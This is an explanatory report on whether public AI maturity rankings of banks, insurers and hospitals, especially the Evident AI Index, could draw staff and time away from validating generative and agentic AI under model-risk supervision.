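# Public AI maturity rankings and the validation of AI in regulated firms

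## What an AI maturity ranking is, and what model validation is

An AI maturity ranking is a published league table that scores firms on how far they have developed and adopted artificial intelligence. Model validation is the assessment of whether a model works as intended, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. A ranking gives large banks and insurers a public reason to adopt more AI and to show that they have it. Their supervisors, the public authorities that oversee the soundness of financial firms, expect them to test their models before relying on them. Whether these two pressures conflict in practice is an empirical question, but they could, because the time and staff used to test one system are not available for launching the next.

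### How a composite ranking works

An AI maturity ranking is a composite indicator, which combines many measurements into one number. Its publisher chooses what to measure, puts the measurements on a common scale, groups them into weighted parts called pillars, and adds the pillars up.

A hypothetical ranking of banks might have two pillars, adoption and safeguards. Adoption carries 60% of the weight and counts the AI use cases (applications of AI to particular tasks) that a bank has announced. Safeguards carries 40% and measures how much the bank has published about its principles for using AI. Bank A scores 80 on adoption and 50 on safeguards, which gives 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. Bank B scores 60 and 75, which gives 66, so it ranks second. Equal weights would put Bank B first, with 67.5 to Bank A's 65, even though neither bank had done anything different.

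Now suppose Bank B moves some of its testers to the teams that launch new use cases. Its adoption score rises from 60 to 65, its total rises to 69, and it overtakes Bank A. The reduced testing doesn't lower its score, because neither pillar measures testing. The safeguards pillar counts published principles, which remain on the bank's website.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for indices that compare countries, warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in some dimensions, and can lead to bad policy when its builders ignore what is hard to measure. It also describes a long-running dispute among statisticians. Some think a single summary figure is worth having, while others would stop at the separate indicators because they find the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The case for a single figure is mostly practical, because people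 can read one number more easily than ninety and the press will report it.

In finance, the main publisher is Evident, a business intelligence firm that published the first Evident AI Index, covering 23 large banks, in January 2023. Kahn (2023) explained in *JPMorgan Chase tops first-of-its-kind ranking of A.I. progress in banking* that consultancies had until then mostly surveyed executives about their own firms, and that such surveys seldom allow anyone to rank one firm against another. Evident now covers more than 100 banks, insurers, payment companies and asset managers. It describes its method as an outside-in assessment, meaning that it scores a firm only from public information, without inspecting the firm's systems. This information includes job postings, LinkedIn profiles, patents, academic papers, financial filings and executives' public statements (Fortune, 2024).

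Banks are among the keenest readers of the index. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, Evident's co-founder, told Kahn that almost all the banks in the first edition had called it the most accurate picture yet of their own position. She also said that the index could measure a bank's capabilities but not how well the bank turned them into financial returns. Kahn reports that investors want such comparisons too. The trade press covers each edition; *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens* (Crosman, 2026) did so in October. A bank that places well may issue a press release the same day, as Royal Bank of Canada did (RBC, 2026). Evident also offers banks private benchmarking and research through the year, so a ranked bank can also be a client.

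### Models and the ways they go wrong

A credit scorecard is an example of a model. It takes a loan applicant's income, debts, payment history and other facts, gives each a weight, and returns a number that represents the chance of repayment. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC's) *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) divides any model into the same three parts: an input component, a processing component that turns inputs into estimates, and a reporting component that turns estimates into something the business can use. The FDIC is one of the three US federal bank supervisors, and its text follows guidance known as SR 11-7, which the other two issued in 2011. Supervisory guidance describes the practice a supervisor expects, but is not itself a binding rule.

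Model risk is the chance of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The FDIC traces it to two main causes. The first is that the model contains errors, anywhere from its theory to its code, or that its developers used poor data. The second is that a bank uses a sound model for something it does not fit. For example, a bank may make bad decisions if it builds a scorecard on salaried borrowers and then applies it to the self-employed. This second problem is easy to overlook when a firm extends a successful tool to new products, because the tool has a good record.

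In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, the three agencies tie the scrutiny a model should get to its materiality, meaning how much it matters to the firm, judged by its purpose and by what depends on its output. A model that sets terms for a large mortgage portfolio is material, while a tool for forecasting branch footfall probably isn't.

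### Who builds, who tests and who checks

Three groups share the work inside a bank, which bankers call the three lines of defence. Developers build the model and test it first, on behalf of a business unit that owns it and answers for its use. Validators, who are independent of both, review the developers' evidence and run their own tests. Internal auditors then examine whether the whole process is working. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks, auditors should check whether policies exist and people follow them, whether validators finish reviews on time, and whether they have the right incentives to find and report faults. The OCC explicitly says that auditors should not repeat the validators' tests.

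A validator who receives the scorecard first checks whether its theory makes sense, whether the data resemble the bank's actual customers, and whether small changes in an input produce large changes in the score. The next step is back-testing, in which the validator takes a period that the developers did not use, compares the predicted defaults with those that occurred, and asks what explains the gap. Monitoring continues after the bank starts using the scorecard, because customers and markets change. If a model has a serious fault, the FDIC expects the bank to withhold it, or to allow it only under tight constraints, until someone has fixed the fault, and to reject the model if nobody can.

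That outcome depends on people who can insist on it. Supervisors call the principle effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed or stopped. An expert who reports to the head of the product launch may keep quiet, an independent reviewer without technical knowledge will miss the fault, and a reviewer who has both but no standing will be ignored. The FDIC suggests judging standing by whether validation has actually led the bank to change models. It also explains that a bank cannot leave this review to the model's users, because they are less likely to question a result that works in their favour.

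The OCC wanted risk-control staff to be able to restrict a model's use, but it also allowed them to grant temporary exceptions to normal validation, subject to deadlines and limits on use. A bank can therefore legitimately launch a model early, and how often it does so matters a lot. In the UK, independent validation is one of the five principles in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the country's banks and insurers.

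### How generative and agentic systems differ from a scorecard

Generative AI means models that produce text, code, images or speech, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Agentic AI means systems in which a model plans and takes several steps, often using tools, with limited human direction. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, treats both as newer additions to the traditional machine learning that banks have long used for prediction.

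Given a loan application, a scorecard returns a number, and it returns the same number if a clerk enters the same facts again. A generative assistant might instead draft the credit memo, the document on which a loan officer bases a decision. The validator's usual methods start to work less well here, and Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), all at Wells Fargo, explain why in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*. The bank did not train the underlying model and can hardly check the enormous body of data it was trained on. The output is prose, so there is no single right answer to compare it with, and scoring it takes carefully designed measures or costly human reviewers. The same request can produce different text. A memo may also get the trend right and the figures wrong, which is harder to catch than nonsense. And because one general-purpose model can do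 many jobs, staff can easily use it for something nobody approved.

An agent would go on to handle the application itself. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe a loan-origination agent that pulls the credit file, verifies income and fills in the form, but waits for a person's approval before each change to the bank's records. They place it in the middle of a five-tier scale of autonomy, which runs from tools that only make suggestions to systems that act without approval inside fixed limits, such as card-fraud software that declines a payment within milliseconds. A system's tier depends on how it is used in practice as well as how it is designed. If the approval logs show that people accept everything by reflex, the system lacks the human control it is claimed to have.

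*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) explains how agents complicate validation. An agent can choose different tools and take a different route to its goal each time, so a round of tests covers only the routes it took during those tests. It may also hand part of the task to another agent, and two agents that each passed alone can still produce a bad outcome together. The vendor can replace the underlying model on its own schedule, leaving the bank running something it did not validate. Above all, an agent acts, so a faulty one may already have written to the database or sent the customer a letter, whereas a faulty scorecard produces a wrong number that a person may catch.

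Traditional model validation is still useful for agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) keeps inventory, validation and monitoring as the basic structure, along with the three lines of defence, and adds that an agent should be validated again when there is a new version of its base model. But validating an agent takes more work than validating a scorecard, and the methods are less settled. In the US, this work also no longer has its own supervisory text, because the agencies left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of SR 26-2 and told banks to determine suitable controls themselves.

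### The claim in four steps

Ranking pressure is the incentive a firm has to raise or defend its place in a public ranking. The claim under examination is that ranking pressure weakens the validation of generative and agentic AI in regulated firms. It needs four things to be true:

1. The score rises with visible deployment.
2. Firms change their conduct to raise the score.
3. The change takes time, staff or authority from validation.
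4. Supervision does not correct it.

The claim fails if any step fails. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole claim about a 24% chance.

The word "visible" in the first step matters because an outside-in assessment can reward only what a firm makes public. A bank may therefore raise its score harmlessly by announcing use cases it validated long ago. The first two steps would then be true and the third false. For the third to be true, the bank has to weaken its validation, for example by shortening the review before launch, moving validators to development, or releasing models despite the head of validation's objections. Even then, a supervisor might notice and make the bank fix the problem.

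Each case bears on one or more of these steps, but seldom on all four. If hospitals changed their conduct after someone began ranking them, that would support the second step by analogy but would not bear on the fourth. If a bank's chatbot failed after a hasty launch, that might illustrate poor testing, but it would support the claim only if the bank rushed partly because it wanted to rank well.

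Alternatively, ranking and validation may improve together, and a high rank and strong validation may both be signs of a well-run firm. A ranking may give credit for responsible practice, so that a firm has to invest in controls to climb. Public attention may lead a board to ask what AI the firm is running, and a complete inventory is the first thing a validator needs. The specialists a bank hires to build AI can also help test it. Agents can do some of the reading and drafting in validation, a use that *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) examines.

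If the claim is right, a bank that responds to ranking pressure should have fewer validators for each use case, shorter reviews, or fewer systems sent back for repair than it would otherwise have had. If the rival account is right, those figures should hold steady or improve. It is difficult to establish what would have happened without that pressure, because banks also adopt AI to cut costs and to keep up with competitors, as the FSB notes. A bank that rushed its testing for those reasons would have done so without any ranking.

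## The Evident AI Index for Banks: how the score is built

Evident released the fifth edition of its bank index in October 2026. It ranks 50 of the world's largest banks, from North America, Europe and parts of Asia-Pacific. JPMorganChase came first, as it has in every edition, followed by Capital One and Royal Bank of Canada. Every bank in the top ten had been there before (Evident, 2026). UBS is now the only European bank in the top ten because HSBC slipped to 11th, according to Euronews' *UBS only European bank in top 10 of AI adoption* (2026).

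The index has come to cover more banks with fewer indicators. The first edition scored 23 banks on 143 indicators. The second scored 50 banks on more than 100, according to *Key Insights*, a summary by the training company CFTE. Evident used 90 indicators in 2024 and has used just over 70 since 2025. If all indicators counted equally, each would have made up about 0.7% of the score in the first edition and up to 1.4% now, so improving on one indicator would add about twice as much to a bank's score as it did then.

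### What each pillar counts

Evident groups the indicators into four pillars and publishes the weight of each.

| Pillar | Weight | What Evident counts |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 45% | Staff in AI development, implementation and model risk; training, career development and hiring schemes |
| Innovation | 30% | Investments in AI companies; research papers; patents; open-source work |
| Leadership | 15% | What the bank publishes about its AI and the results; how much the chief executive and other group leaders talk about it |
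| Transparency | 10% | What the bank publishes about responsible AI; research and partnerships on it; staff who work on it |

For Talent, Evident counts people whose public profiles show that they work on AI or data. It considers both their number and their density (their share of the workforce), so that a very large bank doesn't win on size alone. *Here's the 2025 Evident AI Index* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025) puts the total at more than 90,000 people across the 50 banks, up from 70,000 a year earlier. JPMorganChase had the most, but they made up about one in 40 of its employees, compared with about one in 15 at Capital One.

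Innovation measures investment in future technology. Capital One, for example, had filed more than 1,700 AI patents by 2025, the most of any ranked bank. Evident's *AI Research Trends in Banking* (2026) counted 2,872 AI papers for 2023 to 2025, 56% of them from the top five banks. It acknowledges that paper counts are becoming a less complete measure of maturity, because the leading banks now keep more of their work private.

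The Leadership pillar mostly measures how a bank communicates about AI. In 2025, 48 of the 50 banks issued press releases about AI, and 36 chief executives gave an interview focused on it. Evident also looks for a clear account of the bank's AI strategy and published figures on what it has gained from AI.

Transparency, the smallest pillar, covers responsible AI, the industry's term for the principles and controls meant to keep AI fair, safe and accountable. The first edition (Evident, 2023) gave Talent 40% and Transparency 15%. By the third edition (Evident, 2024), Evident had moved five percentage points from Transparency to Talent, and both weights have stayed the same since. The first edition also had a component called AI Controls, which measured how far banks made specific controls visible, such as changes to their risk management to deal with AI. The 2026 method has no component of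 that name, although some of the content may survive under other headings.

The public data behind these counts come partly from the banks and partly from third parties such as Glassdoor and GitHub. Evident's first report carried a disclaimer that nobody had independently verified the information in it.

### What the weights do to a score

If Evident adds the pillar scores by weight, and each pillar runs from 0 to 100, the total is:

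Total = 0.45 × Talent + 0.30 × Innovation + 0.15 × Leadership + 0.10 × Transparency

Ten more points in Talent add 4.5 to the total score, while ten more in Transparency add 1. A bank that published nothing about responsible AI could in theory still score 90.

Actual scores are much lower than that, so a gain of 4.5 points is large. Finextra's *Which banks are leading the AI adoption race in late 2025?* (2025) reports that Colin Gilbert of Evident gave the average scores for three successive editions as 30.4, 32.8 and just over 36. Ten more points in Talent would therefore raise a bank's score by more than the average rose from one edition to the next.

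The gaps between neighbouring banks can also be small. In the first edition, Royal Bank of Canada came second with 41.4 points and Citigroup third with 39.0, according to *AI & Banking Progress Report*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the results. Under the weights used then, Citigroup could have closed the gap with six more points in Talent or sixteen more in Transparency.

Several rows of the 2026 table show the same thing. The figures are ranks out of 50.

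| Bank | Overall | Talent | Innovation | Leadership | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | 2 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 18 |
| Citigroup | 8 | 5 | 3 | 42 | 19 |
| Lloyds Banking Group | 15 | 10 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| National Australia Bank | 39 | 36 | 48 | 7 | 42 |
| CaixaBank | 40 | 46 | 46 | 10 | 16 |

Capital One fell 20 places in Leadership between 2025 and 2026 but stayed second overall. Citigroup fell 16 places in the same pillar but climbed four overall. CaixaBank rose 24 places in Transparency and three in Innovation but only one overall. A fall of 20 places might reflect a drop of only a few points if many banks have similar scores. Still, these changes offer little evidence that a bank needs to excel in the two smaller pillars to rank well overall.

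The weights also affect which region looks strongest. Finextra reports Evident's finding that North American banks lean on research and patents, while European banks show more rigour in governance and compliance. In 2026, European banks hold one of the top ten places for Innovation, three for Transparency and five for Leadership. A ranking that gave governance 30% and research 10% would probably have more European banks in its top ten, although Evident would need a better public measure of governance than it has now.

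A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the 50 banks, the correlation between overall rank and pillar rank is 0.92 for Talent, 0.87 for Innovation, 0.82 for Transparency and 0.61 for Leadership. The Talent and Innovation correlations are high partly because those pillars make up three-quarters of the total score. The Transparency correlation is more surprising, because that pillar's 10% weight can explain only a little of it. Banks that hire and patent heavily evidently tend to publish more about responsible AI. This gives some support to the rival account, in which a high rank and sound controls are both signs of a well-run firm. But the correlation could also arise because banks with big AI budgets have more people available to write about responsible AI.

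### Metrics that a bank can move

Evident states that it prefers metrics that are well defined, precise and "responsive to direct action or investment" (Evident). Responsive metrics are useful because a bank's managers can act on them. If the ranking shows that a bank trains fewer of its staff than its peers do, the managers can start a training scheme, but they can do little about the bank's country of origin or its history of mergers.

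The same property makes it easier for a bank to pursue a higher score for its own sake. Some indicators take much more effort to improve than others. A chief executive can give an interview about AI in an afternoon, and a communications team can publish a set of ethical principles within weeks, but patents take years and hiring a thousand engineers is expensive. The slow or expensive indicators are mostly in Talent and Innovation. Evident sensibly gives these two categories most of the weight, since a bank would find it hardest to raise its score there without changing anything real.

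Headcounts, however, depend partly on how employees describe themselves online. In its June 2023 talent report, Evident (2023) sorted more than 240 job titles into categories and counted software developers and similar staff as AI implementation staff only if their online profiles mentioned terms such as "AI" or "ML". A developer who added "machine learning" to a LinkedIn page would therefore enter the count without doing any different work. Evident acknowledged the related problems that banks use the same title for very different jobs and that people in some countries use online job platforms more than people in others. Nobody has shown that banks tell staff to edit their profiles, and many developers would do it anyway to improve their own prospects.

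A bank also has to keep improving to hold its place in the ranking, because most of the other banks are improving too. *Here's the 2024 Evident AI Index* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2024) reports that 41 of the 50 banks raised their scores in 2024, but only 21 of those moved up the ranking. In 2025, 47 banks raised their scores.

### Evident's case for the index, and its business

The founders mainly argue that hype had made it hard to tell what companies were doing with AI, and that investors and managers needed a comparison that did not depend on banks' own survey answers. In the launch announcement, Financial IT's *Evident Launches First Index Measuring AI Maturity of the World's Leading Banks* (2023), Mousavizadeh argued that the change was too important to be happening in "a darkened room". Kay Firth-Butterfield, then head of AI at the World Economic Forum and an adviser on the index, hoped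 that openness would produce a race to the top.

Banks have shown some signs of more openness since then. In 2023 Evident found that 8 of the 23 banks had published no principles for responsible AI, according to FF News' *No Evidence of Responsible AI Activity*. By 2025, 42 of 50 banks had a senior executive responsible for it, up from 33 a year before. The two measures differ, and the arrival of generative AI in the meantime gave banks other reasons to appoint such executives. The index may have helped, but these figures don't measure its effect.

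The claim that Evident avoids self-reporting is only partly true. Evident does not ask banks to rate themselves, and patent offices and scientific conferences check at least part of the evidence it counts. But it also counts press releases and LinkedIn profiles, which banks and their employees write about themselves. Because these statements are public, anyone can challenge them. This is an advantage over a confidential survey, in which a bank can exaggerate at no risk.

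Evident has sold membership to the banks it ranks from the start, including access to the data behind each indicator. In 2023 membership included an "executive diagnostic" that would identify a bank's "quick wins". In 2024 Mousavizadeh and Ayles advertised a customised Diagnostic Report comparing a member with chosen peers. One of the uses they listed was helping customers "prepare for the next Index update". The benchmarking Evident now sells uses both private and public data (Evident), while the ranking uses only public data.

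Such an arrangement gives a publisher reason both to keep its customers happy and to protect the credibility of the ranking, since that is what they are paying for. More than half of the banks in the first edition also helped to define the indicators. But involvement has not guaranteed a good result. The head of Nordea's AI hub is a named contributor to the 2024 edition, in which Nordea came 48th.

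For validation, favouritism is probably a lesser concern than the fact that the services make it easier to respond to the ranking. A bank without access to the detailed data knows that it came, say, 30th in Talent, but a member can also find out which indicators it lost points on and direct its budget at those.

### Where validation enters the score

Validators count towards the score, so a bank can improve its position by hiring them. The Talent pillar, which has the largest weight, includes a component called Model Risk Talent. In the 2023 talent report, the job titles in this category included Model Validation, Model Governance and Model Risk Audit.

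How much a bank gains from its model-risk staff depends on how Evident combines the components within each pillar, and Evident publishes weights only for the pillars. If the five components of Talent counted equally, model-risk staff would account for 9% of the total score, almost as much as all of Transparency. If Evident instead pooled all AI staff into one count, a validator would count the same as any other employee, and validators as a group would barely affect the score. In the first edition, about 4% of the staff counted worked on model risk, compared with 30% in AI development and 46% in data engineering.

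If a bank moved ten validators into a team that builds customer-service agents, the effect on its rank would depend on whether the index scores model risk and development separately. If it does, the bank's model-risk score would fall and its development score would rise, and the net effect could go either way. If the index instead counts both groups together, the total would stay the same, and the bank would lose ten reviewers without falling in rank. Either way, the index is better designed in this respect than a ranking that ignores testers.

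Headcount is still a poor measure of validation work. Two banks with 200 validators each would look alike even if one had a backlog of unreviewed systems and the other had none. Headcount also doesn't show whether the validators have the authority to stop a launch, which is central to effective challenge.

None of the 17 groups of indicators in the 2026 method shows whether anyone validated a particular system, what the tests found, or whether the bank withheld the system as a result. The two closest groups are in the Transparency pillar. One covers what a bank publishes about responsible AI, and the other, called Process, appears from Evident's general description of the pillar to concern research and partnerships. In 2025, UBS and Lloyds tied with others at the top of one part of this pillar because they had shared the most about their guardrails. The score depends on how a bank describes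 its guardrails, though a bank that describes them well may also have good ones.

Some of the research that counts under Innovation is relevant to testing. Agentic AI made up 11% of the banks' AI research in the 2026 research report, and much of that work aims to make agents reliable and easier to govern. Capital One has studied using several cooperating agents to audit model risk and compliance. A bank can therefore earn credit for research whether or not it would improve the bank's own validation.

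Outsiders cannot easily close this gap because banks treat validation reports as confidential. In 2023, Mousavizadeh told FF News that many banks had internal programmes for responsible AI but withheld the details, and that no reporting standard existed. A bank with excellent private controls may therefore get a low Transparency score. Evident could probably measure validation more directly if banks published, for example, how many AI systems they reviewed each year and how many they sent back.

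Evident expects governance to matter more. When it introduced the 2026 results, it predicted that banks that can prove what AI delivers and govern it at scale will lead the next phase. The index still gives responsible AI a weight of 10%, the same as in 2024.

### Where deployment enters the score

The first step of the claim is that the score rises with visible deployment. Deployment counts directly in the Leadership pillar, which makes up 15% of the total score. Evident began tracking announcements of use cases for this pillar in 2024, when it found more than 300 across the 50 banks, and it also looks at whether a bank reports the results. Announcements and results together are worth less than 15%, because the pillar also covers the bank's general account of its AI strategy and its executives' public statements.

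A bank gets no credit in the index for an AI system it launches but doesn't discuss publicly. Finextra attributes Capital One's weak 2025 results in Leadership and Transparency largely to its reluctance to discuss its plans and progress. Yet Capital One has deployed AI, including Chat Concierge, a car-buying assistant made up of several agents. Evident called it one of the first agentic systems in banking to deal with customers.

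The score also reflects deployment indirectly, through Talent. Talent includes implementation staff, who put AI into the bank's software, and banks with more AI staff tend to launch more use cases. In 2025 the ten banks with the largest AI workforces rolled out, on average, nearly twice as many use cases as the other forty. Size could explain some of this, because bigger banks have more staff and more places to use AI. Still, a ranking based heavily on hiring will tend to favour banks that deploy a lot, even when it doesn't count the deployments.

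Evident publishes banks' announcements of AI use cases separately, in a quarterly tracker. *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) reports that the 50 banks announced 93 new use cases in the second quarter of 2026, the most on record and 45% more than in the previous quarter. The banks disclosed an outcome, such as hours saved or costs cut, for only 27% of them, down from 41%. Evident concludes that banks are scaling AI faster than they can show evidence of its results.

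The share of announcements with a documented outcome fell from 41% to 27%, but the number barely changed. A rise of 45% to 93 announcements implies about 64 in the first quarter. Banks documented outcomes for about 26 of those 64 and about 25 of the later 93, so nearly all the growth came from announcements without one. (Evident's own first-quarter summary gave 38% instead of 41%, which would lower the 26 to 24.) Many of these systems may be too new to have results. Mousavizadeh has also said, in a statement carried by Finadium's *Evident*, that banks hold back such figures because of competitors and regulators.

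Agentic systems made up 31% of new use cases in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% in the last quarter of 2025 (Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026)). Their number rose from about 7, out of a total of 49 (Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking*), to about 20. In the second quarter, six more banks announced their first agentic system, but Evident thought the technology was spreading to more banks rather than taking on more ambitious tasks.

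These are the systems that validators find hardest to test, so the increase matters even if the ranking did not cause it. But the tracker does not reliably show how many are in use. It includes systems in ideation and pilot as well as in production, according to a chart note in *Evident AI Index sneak preview* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025), so an announced agent may be only a plan. A disclosed outcome also does not show that a bank tested the system properly, because an assistant can save staff thousands of hours and still make errors that nobody has measured.

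The first step therefore holds, but too weakly to support the claim. Announcing more use cases should raise a bank's score a little. However, three-quarters of the score depends on staff, research, patents and investments, and Capital One and Citigroup reached the top ten while ranking 40th and 42nd in the pillar where launches count directly. A bank that wants to climb has much more reason to recruit than to launch a chatbot quickly. If ranking pressure does affect validators, it is more likely to do so through recruitment, because some of the people AI development teams would like to hire already work in validation.

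## Other rankings: insurers, hospitals, and scores for governance

An insurer that moves validators into AI development is more likely to rise in the rankings than a bank that does the same, because Evident's insurance index has no separate component for model-risk staff. The index's second edition, from June 2026, ranks 30 large insurers in North America and Europe on more than 60 indicators, using the same four pillars and weights as the bank index. However, as Evident describes it, the Talent pillar for insurers covers only development staff, implementation staff, training and hiring schemes. Evident may count some validators under responsible AI in the Transparency pillar, where they would carry much less weight.

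Evident again relies almost entirely on public sources (Invezz, *Is insurance AI just a cost-cutter?*, 2025) and again offers paid membership to the firms it ranks.

Zurich made the biggest climb in 2026, from 12th to 4th. Insurance Edge's *Insurers Continue to Invest in AI Says Evident AI Index* (2026) attributed this to rapid growth in AI staff and more disclosed use cases with outcomes. The pillar ranks suggest that the growth in staff mattered more. Zurich rose ten places in Talent and nine in Innovation, but slipped one place in Leadership, the pillar that includes disclosed use cases. Its rivals were also disclosing more. Evident found that 20 of the 30 insurers had reported at least one use case with outcomes, up from 12 a year before.

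Among insurers, the rank correlation between Transparency and the overall ranking is 0.78, close to the 0.82 among banks. Highly ranked firms in both industries therefore tend to publish more about responsible AI, though big budgets could explain this in both.

Press coverage can make these rankings sound like tests of safety. The National described Evident's results for banks in the Middle East and Africa as an index of the use of responsible AI, but Evident scored the banks on its usual four pillars, again giving Talent the most weight. First Abu Dhabi Bank did best in Transparency and Leadership but came third overall, while Emirates NBD came first with high ranks in Leadership, Innovation and Talent. Evident also singled out First Abu Dhabi Bank for using agentic AI in core operations such as payment processing, which is evidence of deployment rather than testing.

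### Rankings from surveys and votes

Fortune launched the AIQ 50 in 2025 to rank the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, on how well they use AI. The ranking scores agentic AI separately. Advisory Board's *Fortune's AIQ 50* (2025) explains that the research firm ETR validated 165 survey responses for the 2025 edition from IT leaders, who assessed their own companies. In September 2026 the list grew to 75 companies, and JPMorgan Chase, which also leads Evident's bank index, moved from third to first.

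Fortune now combines four scores, and also counts a returning company's score from the year before:

- **Self-report:** respondents describe AI spending, implementation and returns at their own company.
- **Peer-report:** they give their impressions of other companies in their sector, including on governance.
- **Peer-selection:** they name the competitor that uses AI most effectively.
- **AI agents:** those whose companies have agents in production report how mature, valuable and widespread the agents are.

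The agents score ties the ranking to deployment much more directly than Evident's method does. A company with no agents in production has nothing to report for this score, even if it has good reasons for waiting. Governance affects the ranking mainly through the impressions of people at other companies, who can know little about how a competitor tests its models.

The 2026 survey was also small, with 167 respondents across 18 sectors, or about nine per sector, although Fortune used earlier ETR survey data as well. The software company ServiceNow sponsors the list, and its AI maturity index provided the framework. Fortune says that ServiceNow cannot appear on the list and does not help choose the companies.

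Newsweek publishes a similar ranking for hospitals, the World's Best Smart Hospitals, with the data company Statista. Newsweek's *World's Best Smart Hospitals 2026* (2025) based 77.5% of the score on recommendations from doctors, managers and other health professionals, 20% on a survey that hospitals filled in about their own technology, and 2.5% on accreditation. AI was one-ninth of the survey, so it directly accounted for only about 2% of the total score.

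Statista did not let people recommend their own hospital. It asked a senior manager at each hospital to "validate" the survey answers, which meant only confirming them. Hospitals also had to give examples for most topics, and Statista checked nominated hospitals against press releases, scientific papers and trade websites. Answering the survey is free, but hospitals must pay to use the ranking's label, according to ICT&health's *The World's Best Smart Hospitals 2026*.

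Lai (2026) reports in *CGH, SGH, NUH lauded as AI innovation leaders* that the weight given to hospitals' own answers rose from 15% in the 2025 edition to 20% and then to 30% in the 2027 edition. Newsweek also added a distinction for leaders in AI, which recognises responsible use alongside implementation and strategic adoption. Reputation still makes up 67.5% of the score, so a hospital would probably climb more by becoming better known than by launching more AI.

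Health systems seem to have trouble validating AI. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports significant gaps in validation and testing environments as AI adoption accelerates. That finding comes from a survey of just over two dozen leaders, and it does not link the gaps to rankings.

### A governance score and bank revenue

Some publishers are trying to score how carefully companies use AI as well as their adoption of it. Just Intelligence, which rates large US companies, plans to include responsible AI in its 2027 rankings. *Responsible AI Data Points*, its consultation on the method, proposes to assess companies only on what they disclose publicly, including whether they have a policy for preventing harm.

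Deloitte's Trustworthy AI Governance Index covers what banks do in more detail. It has 41 indicators in five equally weighted pillars: principles and policy, organisational structure, people and skills, procedures and controls, and monitoring. For *Banking on trust* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 24 heads of AI governance at systemically important banks and 111 senior employees at these and other large banks. It published only aggregate results, so no bank has a public rank.

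Each answer scores from 1 to 5, and Deloitte converts the average into an index from 0 to 100:

Index = (average answer − 1) ÷ 4 × 100

An average answer of 3.4 therefore gives a bank 60 points. Deloitte then used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another while holding others constant, to compare the index with revenue growth at 87 banks. The model controls for how widely the bank uses AI, its country, its number of employees and its age. Leaving out those controls, it is:

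ln(1 + revenue growth) = constant + 0.010 × Index

In the model, 10 more index points are associated with a dependent variable that is 0.10 higher, or roughly 10 percentage points more revenue growth. The average bank's revenue grew by about 10%, so 10 more points correspond to growth of about 20%.

The estimated effect is very large. If the relationship were causal, raising an average bank's index score by one standard deviation (23 points) would increase its revenue growth from 10% to more than 30% a year. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about 20 percentage points per 10 index points. The whole model explains 14% of the variation in growth, or 4% after adjusting for the number of variables.

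The way Deloitte collected the data could create a correlation even if governance had no effect, because the same person reported on a bank's governance and on its revenue. According to the appendix, growth is partly a forecast, since it runs from the latest reported year to the following expected year. An optimistic executive might both rate the bank's controls highly and expect good results. The main text, however, describes growth as the change between two earlier years. Deloitte did not check the revenue figures against audited accounts, and it had to correct some that appeared to be in the wrong units.

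Causation could also run the other way, because a bank with fast-growing revenue can afford more compliance staff. Good management could also improve both governance and revenue growth. Deloitte surveyed each bank only once. A more convincing study would follow the same banks over several years and check whether growth rose after governance improved.

Deloitte discloses most of this in its appendix. It warns that the regression does not establish cause, that influence may run both ways, and that no bank in the revenue sample had revenue of $5 billion or more, so the result may not hold for the largest banks. Deloitte's web summary omits these warnings and carries the heading "Governance drives growth". Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. This is a reason to give the appendix more weight than the heading, though it doesn't make the result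 false.

The index is more clearly related to deployment. On average, banks that score ten points higher have fully implemented AI in about 0.65 more business areas, out of ten. This fits the rival account, in which good controls and wide adoption go together, though it relies on the same kind of self-reporting.

How people rate a bank's governance seems to depend on their job. None of the 24 heads of AI governance gave answers that put their bank in the top tier, compared with 16% of the other respondents. The governance heads also scored their banks lower on procedures and controls (58 against 67) and on monitoring (55 against 66). The two groups work at different sets of banks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a ranking that relied on senior executives' answers could easily overstate how well controls work.

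### What moved a transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that develop large general-purpose AI models on what they disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile it from 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover training data, computing power, testing, and how people use the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how each of the index's three editions worked.

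| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers gathered public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports, including new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new way of collecting information. Companies could disclose information in their reports that they had never published, and on average they did so for 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company scored in both years published something new, and some set up internal processes to prepare for the index. This is good evidence that firms will change what they disclose when someone scores them. It is weaker evidence that they will change other conduct, since a company can describe its testing without doing more of it.

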